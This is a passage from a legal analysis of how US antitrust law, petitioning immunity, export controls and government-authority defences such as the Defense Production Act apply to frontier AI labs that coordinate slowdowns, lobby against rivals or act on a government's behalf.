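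The Court distinguished a civil-rights boycott whose organizers sought equal treatment, not higher pay for their own work. Labs that jointly withheld new models until Congress passed a safety law would argue that they were more like the civil-rights campaigners. A judge would notice that the law might also protect the labs from new competitors. The labs could lobby for the law together, but that would not by itself permit them to agree not to sell.

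### How the risk depends on the design of a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which labs test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developer has met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead argues that the legal risk of such a scheme grows with the commitment it requires.

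| Design | Who decides that a lab must pause | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each lab | Intermediate |
| Pausing agreement | The labs, under a contract with one another | High, and possibly per se illegal |
| Legal requirement | The government | Very low, because the labs are obeying a law |

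Using a mutual auditor doesn't remove the labs' antitrust risk, even if they never sign a contract with one another. If Lab B's model fails a test, Lab A still has to stop work, so a court could treat the auditor as the hub of a conspiracy, much as the cinema chain was in *Interstate Circuit*. An auditor that only checks each lab against that lab's own published rules is much safer, provided it doesn't pass one lab's plans to another.

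A voluntary pause is lawful but may achieve little. According to the Anthropic essay that Felstead discusses, a lab that paused alone would only change which lab was ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

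OpenAI's charter could create antitrust risk because it commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help. If the two companies acted on the clause, a court might therefore see an agreement to restrict output. The charter is so vague about when the commitment applies that this may never happen.

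### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

According to Berkowitz, Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

In his essay, Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting. Under pacing, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. But he saw that limits agreed between companies raised a legal problem. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the labs didn't need to wait for a waiver.

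The administration and its allies were hostile to the proposal. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Each lab can legally slow down alone without a waiver, but Sacks ignored the prisoner's dilemma that made them want to act together.

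President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", the Associated Press reports. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that the regulations would keep out new companies while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion.

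Some senators had been more sympathetic. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law when four subscribers sued the labs on 18 September.

### The case against the labs in Buist v. Anthropic

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California, seeking treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint's central claim, that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. It contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

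The complaint relies heavily on the request for a waiver. It argues that Amodei wouldn't have asked for one unless he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's decision not to wait shows intent. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind for some weeks. The complaint doesn't accuse the labs of faking their fears, and it doesn't have to, because sincerity is a poor defence under *Professional Engineers*.

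The plaintiffs will have trouble showing that the labs agreed on anything definite. The replies that Berkowitz quotes don't set a date or limit any model. Four executives can think that the industry is moving too fast without promising one another to slow down, so a judge could dismiss the case under *Twombly*. Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence of an agreement, but how much it helps them depends on what the companies were working on. Joint testing or security work would be much easier to defend than a schedule for releasing models.

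The request for a waiver could also help the labs, because a company that asks permission to make an agreement may not have made it yet. Public calls for regulation don't help the plaintiffs much, since petitioning immunity generally protects such calls and the plaintiffs say they don't object to the labs asking for laws or an exemption.

Proving a loss may be harder still. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, which left little time for a slowdown to make anyone's subscription worse. If they later prove that 20 million people paid $20 a month for subscriptions that were worth 5% less for six months, the loss would be $6 per person and $120 million in total, or $360 million after trebling. Any one of the four companies might have to pay all of it, because federal antitrust law gives a defendant no right to make the others contribute.

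An injunction could matter more to Anthropic than that sum, because it could block the agreed limits that Amodei wants. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can also demand the labs' internal messages. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reported on 3 October that the case was still at the complaint stage and that the court had not certified a class. The court must do so before the four subscribers can represent everyone else.

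Later events didn't give the labs clear permission to slow down together. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

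According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had delayed training. He calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", a description that a careful antitrust lawyer would also recommend. The *Buist* plaintiffs could argue that the delay carried out the September agreement. Courts give such arguments more weight if a company's conduct would have made sense only if its competitors did the same, but Anthropic could say that it had safety reasons to wait regardless of what the others did.

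### Exemption, guidance or neither

The waiver that Amodei requested would offer only limited protection if it came from an agency alone. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they generally cannot stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Congress can, and it has already provided a way to protect some agreements approved under the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national security.

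Congress could also build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit plaintiffs to their actual losses. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, if they are transparent, temporary and open to review. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring labs to stop at defined danger thresholds, because labs that stopped to obey it would not be conspiring.

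Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an exemption. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the developers' incentives were the real problem and wanted the government to regulate AI directly. The most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance from the agencies would help. At least one respondent would have accepted an exemption, for fear that unregulated coordination would gradually lead to worse conduct.

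The respondents disagreed about what guidance should permit. One objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and agencies would soon be weighing other social goals too. This objection is serious for a slowdown, because agencies can use guidance to explain how labs can share test results without sharing business plans, but they can't easily use it to approve an agreement whose main benefit is that the labs compete less.

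In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, dissented from the withdrawal. In the first half of 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work, according to Felstead. So although Ferguson is suspicious of an exemption, he may still support narrower guidance.

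Labs could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's respondents liked this option, and one stressed that the answers would have to be prompt. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about Covid-19 public health projects within seven days of getting the necessary information.

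A favourable letter would probably be enough for joint testing, where a private lawsuit would be weak. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models without any exemption. But a letter would give labs little protection if they agreed to a real slowdown, since the next group of subscribers could still sue.

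### Sharing information about model copying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information to detect distillation by Chinese labs. This is much easier to defend than a slowdown because it helps each company enforce its own terms. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had promised builders enough cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some builders ordered the full amount from several makers and kept the extra when prices rose. The makers exchanged details of their contracts to catch these builders, and the Supreme Court held that this was lawful.

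Lab A may therefore warn Lab B that a group of accounts with the same payment details is sending thousands of suspicious requests. Lab B can look for the same pattern and decide for itself whether to close any accounts. The labs could also try to rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law. However, it is unclear whether copying a model through fake accounts counts as a cyber threat under the Act.

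The risk rises sharply if the labs decide together whom to cut off. An agreement that no American lab will serve Moonshot, for example, would be a group boycott even if Moonshot had broken every lab's terms. The Fashion Guild was also fighting copyists, and the Court still held its boycott illegal. The labs' boycott might not be per se illegal, because in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) the Court largely limited the per se rule to boycotters with market power or control over something their target needs. The three biggest labs had almost 90% of the enterprise market, which would make it harder to argue that the rule doesn't apply, though Moonshot could still use open-weight models.

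The labs can also share account patterns and methods of attack with one another fairly safely, but not future prices, release dates or training plans, which competitors could use to coordinate. They should choose their defences separately. If they all agreed to hide their models' reasoning from customers to stop copyists from learning from it, they would be agreeing to sell every customer a worse product.

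## May a lab ask the government to restrict its rivals?

Lab A may ask Congress, a regulator or a court to restrict Lab B. Antitrust law doesn't punish it for asking, even if its only aim is to put Lab B out of business. Lawyers call this protection petitioning immunity, or the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after the two cases that established it. The immunity doesn't excuse bribery, fabricated evidence or lawsuits filed only to waste a rival's time. A government can also restrict Lab C, which Lab A can hardly affect by cutting prices, but Lab A can't control what the government decides.

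### Why a selfish motive does not matter

In the early 1950s, railroads in the eastern United States competed with trucking companies for long-distance freight. A group of railroads hired a public relations firm, which argued that heavy trucks wrecked the roads and broke traffic laws. The firm disguised much of its material as the spontaneous opinion of independent citizens. The campaign helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. Forty-one truck operators sued, and the trial judge found that the railroads' sole purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors.

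The truckers still lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). The Court reasoned that officials can represent people only if people are free to tell them what they want, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. It added that people who hope to profit from a law probably supply much of the information that governments need. Because the Sherman Act regulates business and not politics, even the disguised publicity did not violate it.

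This reasoning applies well to Lab A, which knows more than most officials about how frontier models fail and would also profit if the government stopped Lab B. Even if Lab A's directors wrote in an email that they wanted a licensing law because Lab B couldn't meet the conditions, the email would not make their lobbying an antitrust violation.

The email could still hurt them in a dispute about something else. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused a miners' union and the large coal companies of conspiring to drive small ones out of business. Part of the alleged plan was to persuade the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for companies that sold coal to the government. The Court held that such lobbying is legal even when it is part of a wider scheme that violates the Sherman Act, and that the small company could not recover losses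 caused by the Secretary's decision.

But the immunity did not cover the private agreement between the union and the large companies. The Court also said a judge may let jurors hear about the lobbying if it helps explain the purpose of the other conduct. If Lab A lobbied against Lab B while signing exclusive contracts with Lab B's chip suppliers, the directors' email could help prove the purpose of the contracts.

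### When a petition is only a sham

A company loses the immunity if it uses the process of government, rather than the result, to hurt a competitor. The U.S. Supreme Court drew this distinction in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991). One company controlled about 95% of the billboards in Columbia, South Carolina, when Omni tried to enter the market. The established company then lobbied the city council, which restricted new billboards. The Court found no sham, because the company wanted the restrictions themselves and got them.

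Omni also asked for an exception where officials conspire with a private company to stifle competition. The Court refused, partly because almost all successful lobbying ends with an official agreeing to help. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Shields Local Officials From Antitrust Suits* quotes a lawyer for a builders' association who complained that back-room deals or campaign contributions could now decide who gets business.

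The U.S. Supreme Court's *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) involved much more abusive tactics. Established trucking companies had allegedly agreed to oppose nearly every competitor's application for operating rights, whatever its merits. They paid for the objections from a joint fund and publicized the plan so that competitors would give up applying. The Court let the antitrust claim go ahead because the companies had allegedly tried to shut their competitors out of the agencies and courts.

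Lab A might try the same against Lab B, which needs permits for its data centres. If Lab A objects to one site because the generators would break air-quality limits, the immunity protects it, even if its directors welcome the delay. If it files the same weak objection against every site, expecting to lose each time but to gain six months, Lab B has a good argument that the objections are a sham.

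A single lawsuit gets stronger protection. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), film studios had sued a Palm Springs resort for copyright infringement because it rented films on videodisc to guests to watch in their rooms, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The studios lost, and the resort's owners argued that the suit had been a sham.

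The Court set a two-step test, which the Tenth Circuit's *Cardtoons, L.C.* (1999) quotes. The target must first show that the lawsuit was objectively baseless. A judge may consider whether the company sued to hurt a competitor through the litigation process itself only after the target has shown this. The studios had reasonable grounds for their claim, so their motives were irrelevant.

Lab A may therefore sue Lab B for copying its model's outputs if the claim is reasonable, even if Lab A's directors mainly hope to distract Lab B's engineers. A long series of lawsuits is riskier. In *USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council* (1994), the Ninth Circuit asked whether unions had filed 29 legal actions without regard to their merits. It found no sham because more than half had succeeded.

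### Packing a private standards body

The immunity is weaker when a company lobbies a private organization. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires wanted to keep plastic tubing out of a private association's safety code, which many states and cities adopted as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. They won the vote without breaking the association's rules. The Supreme Court still held that petitioning immunity did not protect them, because the people deciding had a financial interest in the outcome and did not answer to the public.

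This case matters for AI because private bodies may end up setting the tests. Amodei would let the government authorize private organizations to evaluate models, and he has supported Hassabis's idea for a body resembling FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. If Lab A packed such a body's committee and got it to adopt a test that only Lab B would fail, Lab B could sue, at least over customers it lost because of the vote itself. Lab A would be much safer arguing for the same test before Congress.

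### Lies, bribes and undisclosed lobbying

The Supreme Court tolerated the railroads' deception because it took place in a political campaign. In *California Motor Transport*, the Court said that misrepresentations are not immune from antitrust law when made to a court or agency that is judging a particular case. The same false chart might therefore be protected in a campaign for a bill, but not in a hearing on Lab B's licence.

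Knowingly making a significant false statement to a federal agency is a crime that carries up to five years in prison, and lying under oath is perjury. If Lab A asks for an investigation of Lab B, it should send genuine test results and admit what it doesn't know. An accurate report can get results quickly, as Amazon's warning about Anthropic's models did.

Bribery doesn't automatically turn lobbying into a sham, because the Court in *Omni* left corruption to the criminal law. Lab A's directors could still face up to 15 years in prison for bribing a federal official. The Lobbying Disclosure Act generally requires a company with its own lobbyists to register and to report each quarter how much it spends on lobbying and which issues it lobbies on. The Act mainly covers direct contact with officials, so a publicity campaign like the railroads' could fall outside it.

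### What the labs have asked for

The mandatory testing that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover four risks, as Amodei describes it:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block a model only for these four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their model weights and promptly report safety incidents.

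The proposal might disappoint Lab A's directors. It lets the government block a model's deployment, but Lab B might still be able to train the model and use it internally, and the directors fear that Lab B will lose control of the model as soon as it exists. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may eventually need stricter rules, as nuclear materials do, but he thinks it is too early to write them.

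Anthropic had earlier supported weaker laws, including SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei calls them transparency legislation because they require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. They don't stop Lab B from building anything, but they could give officials the evidence to stop it later.

The industry also spends heavily on elections, though not all on the same side. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored RAISE. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. American companies can't donate directly to candidates for federal office, but they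 can usually spend unlimited amounts independently of the campaigns.

Lab B can therefore lobby against Lab A's proposals with the same immunity. Even if Lab A wins, its victory may not last. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Noerr*, Pennsylvania had passed a new law that let trucks carry heavier loads.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes regulation to protect itself instead of the public. David Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of this. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks a regulator would make models wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without the same limits. (The DMV is the American office that licenses drivers.) The Washington Examiner argues that Anthropic can afford independent testing and a compliance staff, but a ten-person start-up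 can't.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He said that SB 53 exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that the federal testing Anthropic favours would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also said that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow only the very best models, not those catching up, and that this would hurt the leading labs' business.

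This answers the start-up objection fairly well, but it would not reassure Lab B, which is large enough for the rules to cover. A growing challenger might also lose its exemption just as it began to threaten the leader, and would then have to pay for compliance staff that the leader already had.

A rule that applies only to the most capable models restrains the leader first. If Lab A were twelve months ahead of Lab B, and testing delayed Lab A by three months while Lab B kept working, the lead would shrink to nine months. An expensive licence that every frontier lab needed would instead help Lab A if it could afford the licence more easily than Lab B. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore much stronger against some rules than others.

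Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they must follow food-safety and labour laws. The comparison helps show that regulation needn't destroy competition, but entering the frontier AI market is much harder than opening a restaurant because it requires a billion-dollar training run. Because there are only a few frontier labs, a rule that drove out even one would matter for competition.

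### What chip controls can do to a foreign rival

Export controls could slow Lab C even if its own government funds it. Chinese developers had avoided earlier controls by renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop this.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier lab needs. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between them. Data centres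 that already provided this much computing power have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter said Moonshot expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. At one release a year, it would release two major models in two years instead of four. This slowdown could be very valuable to a company with only a year's lead, but Moonshot would still be building frontier models.

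The figure is also a forecast, reported only a week after the rule took effect, and it assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas access. Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, had already fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on American labs' better defences against distillation, which labs can build without the government's help. The source also said the new rule could delay the model until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes pressure from both the US government and American AI companies.

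Chinese companies can adapt too. In November, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which the company says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. The Washington Examiner argues that the 2022 chip controls backfired because China responded by spending billions of dollars on its own chip industry. Controls might therefore give Lab A an extra year or two but leave it with a more independent rival later.

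It is unclear how much the labs' lobbying influenced the November rule. Amodei had called for tighter chip controls, but BIS (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

### What Lab A risks by asking

Officials may refuse, as the Treasury Secretary did when he ruled out a pause, or they may change their minds. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Ten months later, the government tightened access to computing power in overseas data centres. That rule could also change, because BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and the companies that lose business will lobby.

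A government that restricts Lab B or Lab C may also restrict Lab A. Anthropic had supported export controls on chips for years before the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's models. The restriction was temporary, but Kahn reports that it helped prompt the British government to study what would happen if Britain lost access to American frontier models. Foreign customers who worry about losing access may buy from Lab C instead.

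Mandatory testing carries a similar risk, because Lab A's next model might fail while Lab B's passed.

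## Does acting for the government make it lawful?

A US official's request would not make it lawful for Lab A to stop Lab B. A government contract would protect Lab A only if the government could lawfully do the same thing itself. A formal order gives stronger protection, but only for the kinds of act its authorizing statute covers. Congress can legalize far more, even retroactively, as it did for phone companies in 2008.

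| What Lab A has | Protection from antitrust claims | Protection if Lab A hacks Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| An official's encouragement | None | Almost none |
| A government contract | Usually none | Only if the agency had lawful power to order the intrusion |
| An order under the Defense Production Act | Strong, for whatever the order requires | Almost certainly none, because the Act doesn't provide for hacking |
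| A statute that clearly permits the act | Full | Full under US law, if the statute is constitutional |

### An official's encouragement

In the mid-1930s, major oil companies in the Midwest agreed to buy surplus gasoline from small refiners, who would otherwise have sold it cheaply and pulled prices down. The companies argued that federal officials knew of and approved the purchases. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld their criminal convictions. It held that the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme, because Congress had created a formal way to obtain immunity and the companies hadn't used it.

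If a cabinet secretary privately urged Lab A and Lab B to slow down together, their agreement to do so would be about as risky legally as one made without the urging.

A state government can protect a company from federal antitrust law, but it has to do more than encourage the company's conduct. *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) concerned a California law that required wine producers to set prices and punished wholesalers who sold for less. The Supreme Court held that state-action immunity applies only if the state clearly adopts the restraint as its own policy and actively supervises it. California failed the second condition because no official checked whether the prices were reasonable.

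California could pass a law that limits the pace of frontier development. Labs that followed it would probably be immune from antitrust suits if state officials reviewed each limit and could reject it, but probably not if the state left the limits to a committee of lab executives. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court refused immunity to a state board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. State-action immunity covers only antitrust law, so California could not excuse a federal computer crime.

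### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), the president can require companies to accept federal contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains.

Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, no person or company is liable for damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

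If the Defense Department gives priority to its contract with Lab A, and a chip supplier therefore has to send Lab A the chips it had promised to Lab B, Lab B can't recover damages from the supplier. It probably couldn't recover damages from Lab A for inducing the breach either, provided Lab A ordered only what the defence contract needed. If Lab A used the priority to collect extra chips and keep them from Lab B, it would be breaking the priority programme's rules rather than complying with an order.

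In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court extended this protection to informal requests. McDonnell Douglas had delivered airliners late because the government wanted military production for the Vietnam War to come first, and officials had often preferred persuasion to formal orders. The case differs from *Socony-Vacuum* because these officials were carrying out a priorities programme that Congress had authorized, while the oil companies had only the approval of officials who had no power to give them immunity.

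Section 707 probably wouldn't protect Lab A if an official cited the DPA while ordering it to delete Lab B's weights. The DPA lets the president rearrange contracts and supplies, but nothing in it provides for breaking into a competitor's network. Although section 707 covers invalid orders too, a court would probably find that an order so far outside the DPA was never issued under it.

The protection also doesn't oblige the government to pay if a company loses or settles. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the military had ordered them to produce for use in Vietnam, wanted the government to cover their share of a settlement with veterans. The Supreme Court refused, holding that section 707 provides a defence against claims, not a right to reimbursement.

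Most of the DPA's powers expire on 11 December 2026. The stopgap law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the date from 30 September, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that it was enacted in early September. Congress has let the powers lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that section 707 and section 708, which covers agreements between companies, don't expire with the rest. A lapse would therefore stop the president from issuing new priority orders, but companies that had obeyed earlier orders would keep their section 707 defence.

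A House bill would extend the expiring powers to 2031. It would also limit the president's use of the priority power to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

### Agreements that the government approves

Section 708 is the closest thing in existing law to the waiver that Amodei asked for. It gives companies a defence to antitrust claims, both federal and state, if they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Labs that wanted to use it for a coordinated slowdown would normally need all of the following:

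1. The president finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it.
2. The official in charge gets the attorney general's approval to consult the companies.
3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that this official chairs and that representatives of the attorney general and the FTC attend. The official must keep a full transcript.
4. The official approves the agreement, certifies that it is necessary, and sends it to Congress.
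5. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, publishes a finding that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose.

Even then, the government must actively supervise the agreement, and a lab using the defence would have to prove it kept to the terms. The defence fails if a plaintiff shows that the lab acted in order to violate antitrust law. The attorney general or the official in charge can end or change the agreement at any time, and it expires after five years unless they renew it. The participants must be reasonably representative of their industry, which would make it hard for Lab A to use section 708 for an agreement with one friendly lab against the rest.

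The federal government has used this procedure. In July 2020 the attorney general cleared a pandemic agreement proposed by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to the Antitrust Division's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). A notice in the Federal Register (2026) records a similar finding on 17 April 2026 for nuclear energy companies working together to secure the country's supply of reactor fuel. President Trump had ordered officials to seek that cooperation in May 2025, eleven months earlier. If labs waited that long for clearance, Lab A would use up nearly all of its one-year lead.

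Nobody has tested whether section 708 could cover an agreement to build less. The text requires only that an agreement help provide for the national defence, so a pause to keep AI agents from attacking military networks might qualify. However, the section's heading mentions expanding production, and the nuclear companies want more fuel. The political obstacle looks larger, because the agreement would need approval from an administration that called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging".

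### What a government contract covers

Contractors sometimes share the government's protection from lawsuits. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the diverted water washed away part of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable, because Congress had validly authorized the work and the contractor had done only what the government told it to.

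The Court applied a related defence to product design in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three things are true:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment matched them
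- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not

Suppose Lab A sells the military an AI agent for hacking foreign networks, and the agent spreads to an American hospital. Lab A would cite *Boyle*, but it might struggle to show that anyone had approved precise specifications, because nobody can yet specify in advance everything a frontier model will do. The warning requirement would also put pressure on Lab A to tell the military about bad test results it might prefer to withhold.

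The Supreme Court held in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) that a contractor doesn't share the government's immunity if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The Navy had hired a marketing company to send recruiting messages to young adults who had agreed to receive them. A 40-year-old man who said he had never agreed got one and sued.

The Court reduced the practical value of *Yearsley* again in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026). Immigration detainees sued the company running their detention centre, alleging that it forced them to work. When the trial judge rejected the company's *Yearsley* defence, it tried to appeal immediately, but the Court ruled that it had to wait because *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. If Lab A relied on a government contract, Lab B could therefore demand Lab A's internal messages and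 take the case to trial before any appeals court considered the defence.

### When an official asks for a crime

The contractor cases concern civil suits. In a criminal case, Lab A's directors would rely on the public-authority defence, which excuses someone who breaks the law on behalf of an official with the power to authorize it. The usual example is an undercover informant who buys drugs for the police. In most federal courts, the defence fails if the official lacked that power, even if the defendant honestly believed the official had it.

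The best precedent for the directors is *United States v. Barker* (1976), in which a federal appeals court overturned two men's convictions over a break-in that the White House wanted. In 1971 Howard Hunt, a White House consultant who had worked for the CIA, recruited Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez to enter the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Ellsberg had leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, and Barker and Martinez believed they were helping with a national-security operation. The court ruled for them by two votes to one, largely because they might reasonably have relied on Hunt's apparent authority.

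However, the two judges in the majority gave different reasons, and most later courts have declined to follow them. The same appeals court upheld the conviction of John Ehrlichman, the presidential adviser who had approved the operation. Lab A's directors would resemble Ehrlichman more than the burglars, because they would be giving the orders and have lawyers to consult.

A separate defence applies if an official wrongly tells someone that an act is legal. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police had let civil-rights demonstrators protest across the street from a courthouse, and the state then convicted their leader of picketing near it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. This defence might help an engineer who disconnects an escaped AI system after an FBI agent says it is legal. A company that spends months planning to ruin a competitor would find it much harder to show that it reasonably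 relied on an official's remark.

### Hacking on behalf of an agency

The CFAA's exception for police and intelligence agencies covers "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" but doesn't mention contractors. If Lab A's engineers worked under the direction of National Security Agency (NSA) officers who chose the target and approved each step, Lab A could argue fairly convincingly that the operation was the agency's own. The argument would be much weaker if an official asked Lab A to deal with Lab B and let the company decide how.

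The words "lawfully authorized" are a larger obstacle when the target is American. The Constitution generally requires a warrant before the government searches or seizes private property. In 2021 a federal judge in Texas let the FBI enter hundreds of American computers and delete malicious programs that hackers had left there. The warrant covered the hackers' programs, not the owners' data. A judge would need a legal basis to let the FBI wipe Lab B's weights, and training a dangerous model is not a crime.

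A presidential order might not be enough either. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike he thought would endanger the troops. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this without authorization from Congress. If a president sent Lab A to destroy Lab B's model and no statute authorized it, Lab B would rely heavily on that case.

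US law gives the government more freedom to act against Lab C. The president can approve a covert action abroad in a written finding, and the statute allows for the possibility that agencies will use contractors. A finding can't authorize a violation of the Constitution or a federal statute, so Lab A's actions would still need to fall within the CFAA's exception. Lab A would also have no protection in the courts of Lab C's country.

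### Proposals to let companies hack back

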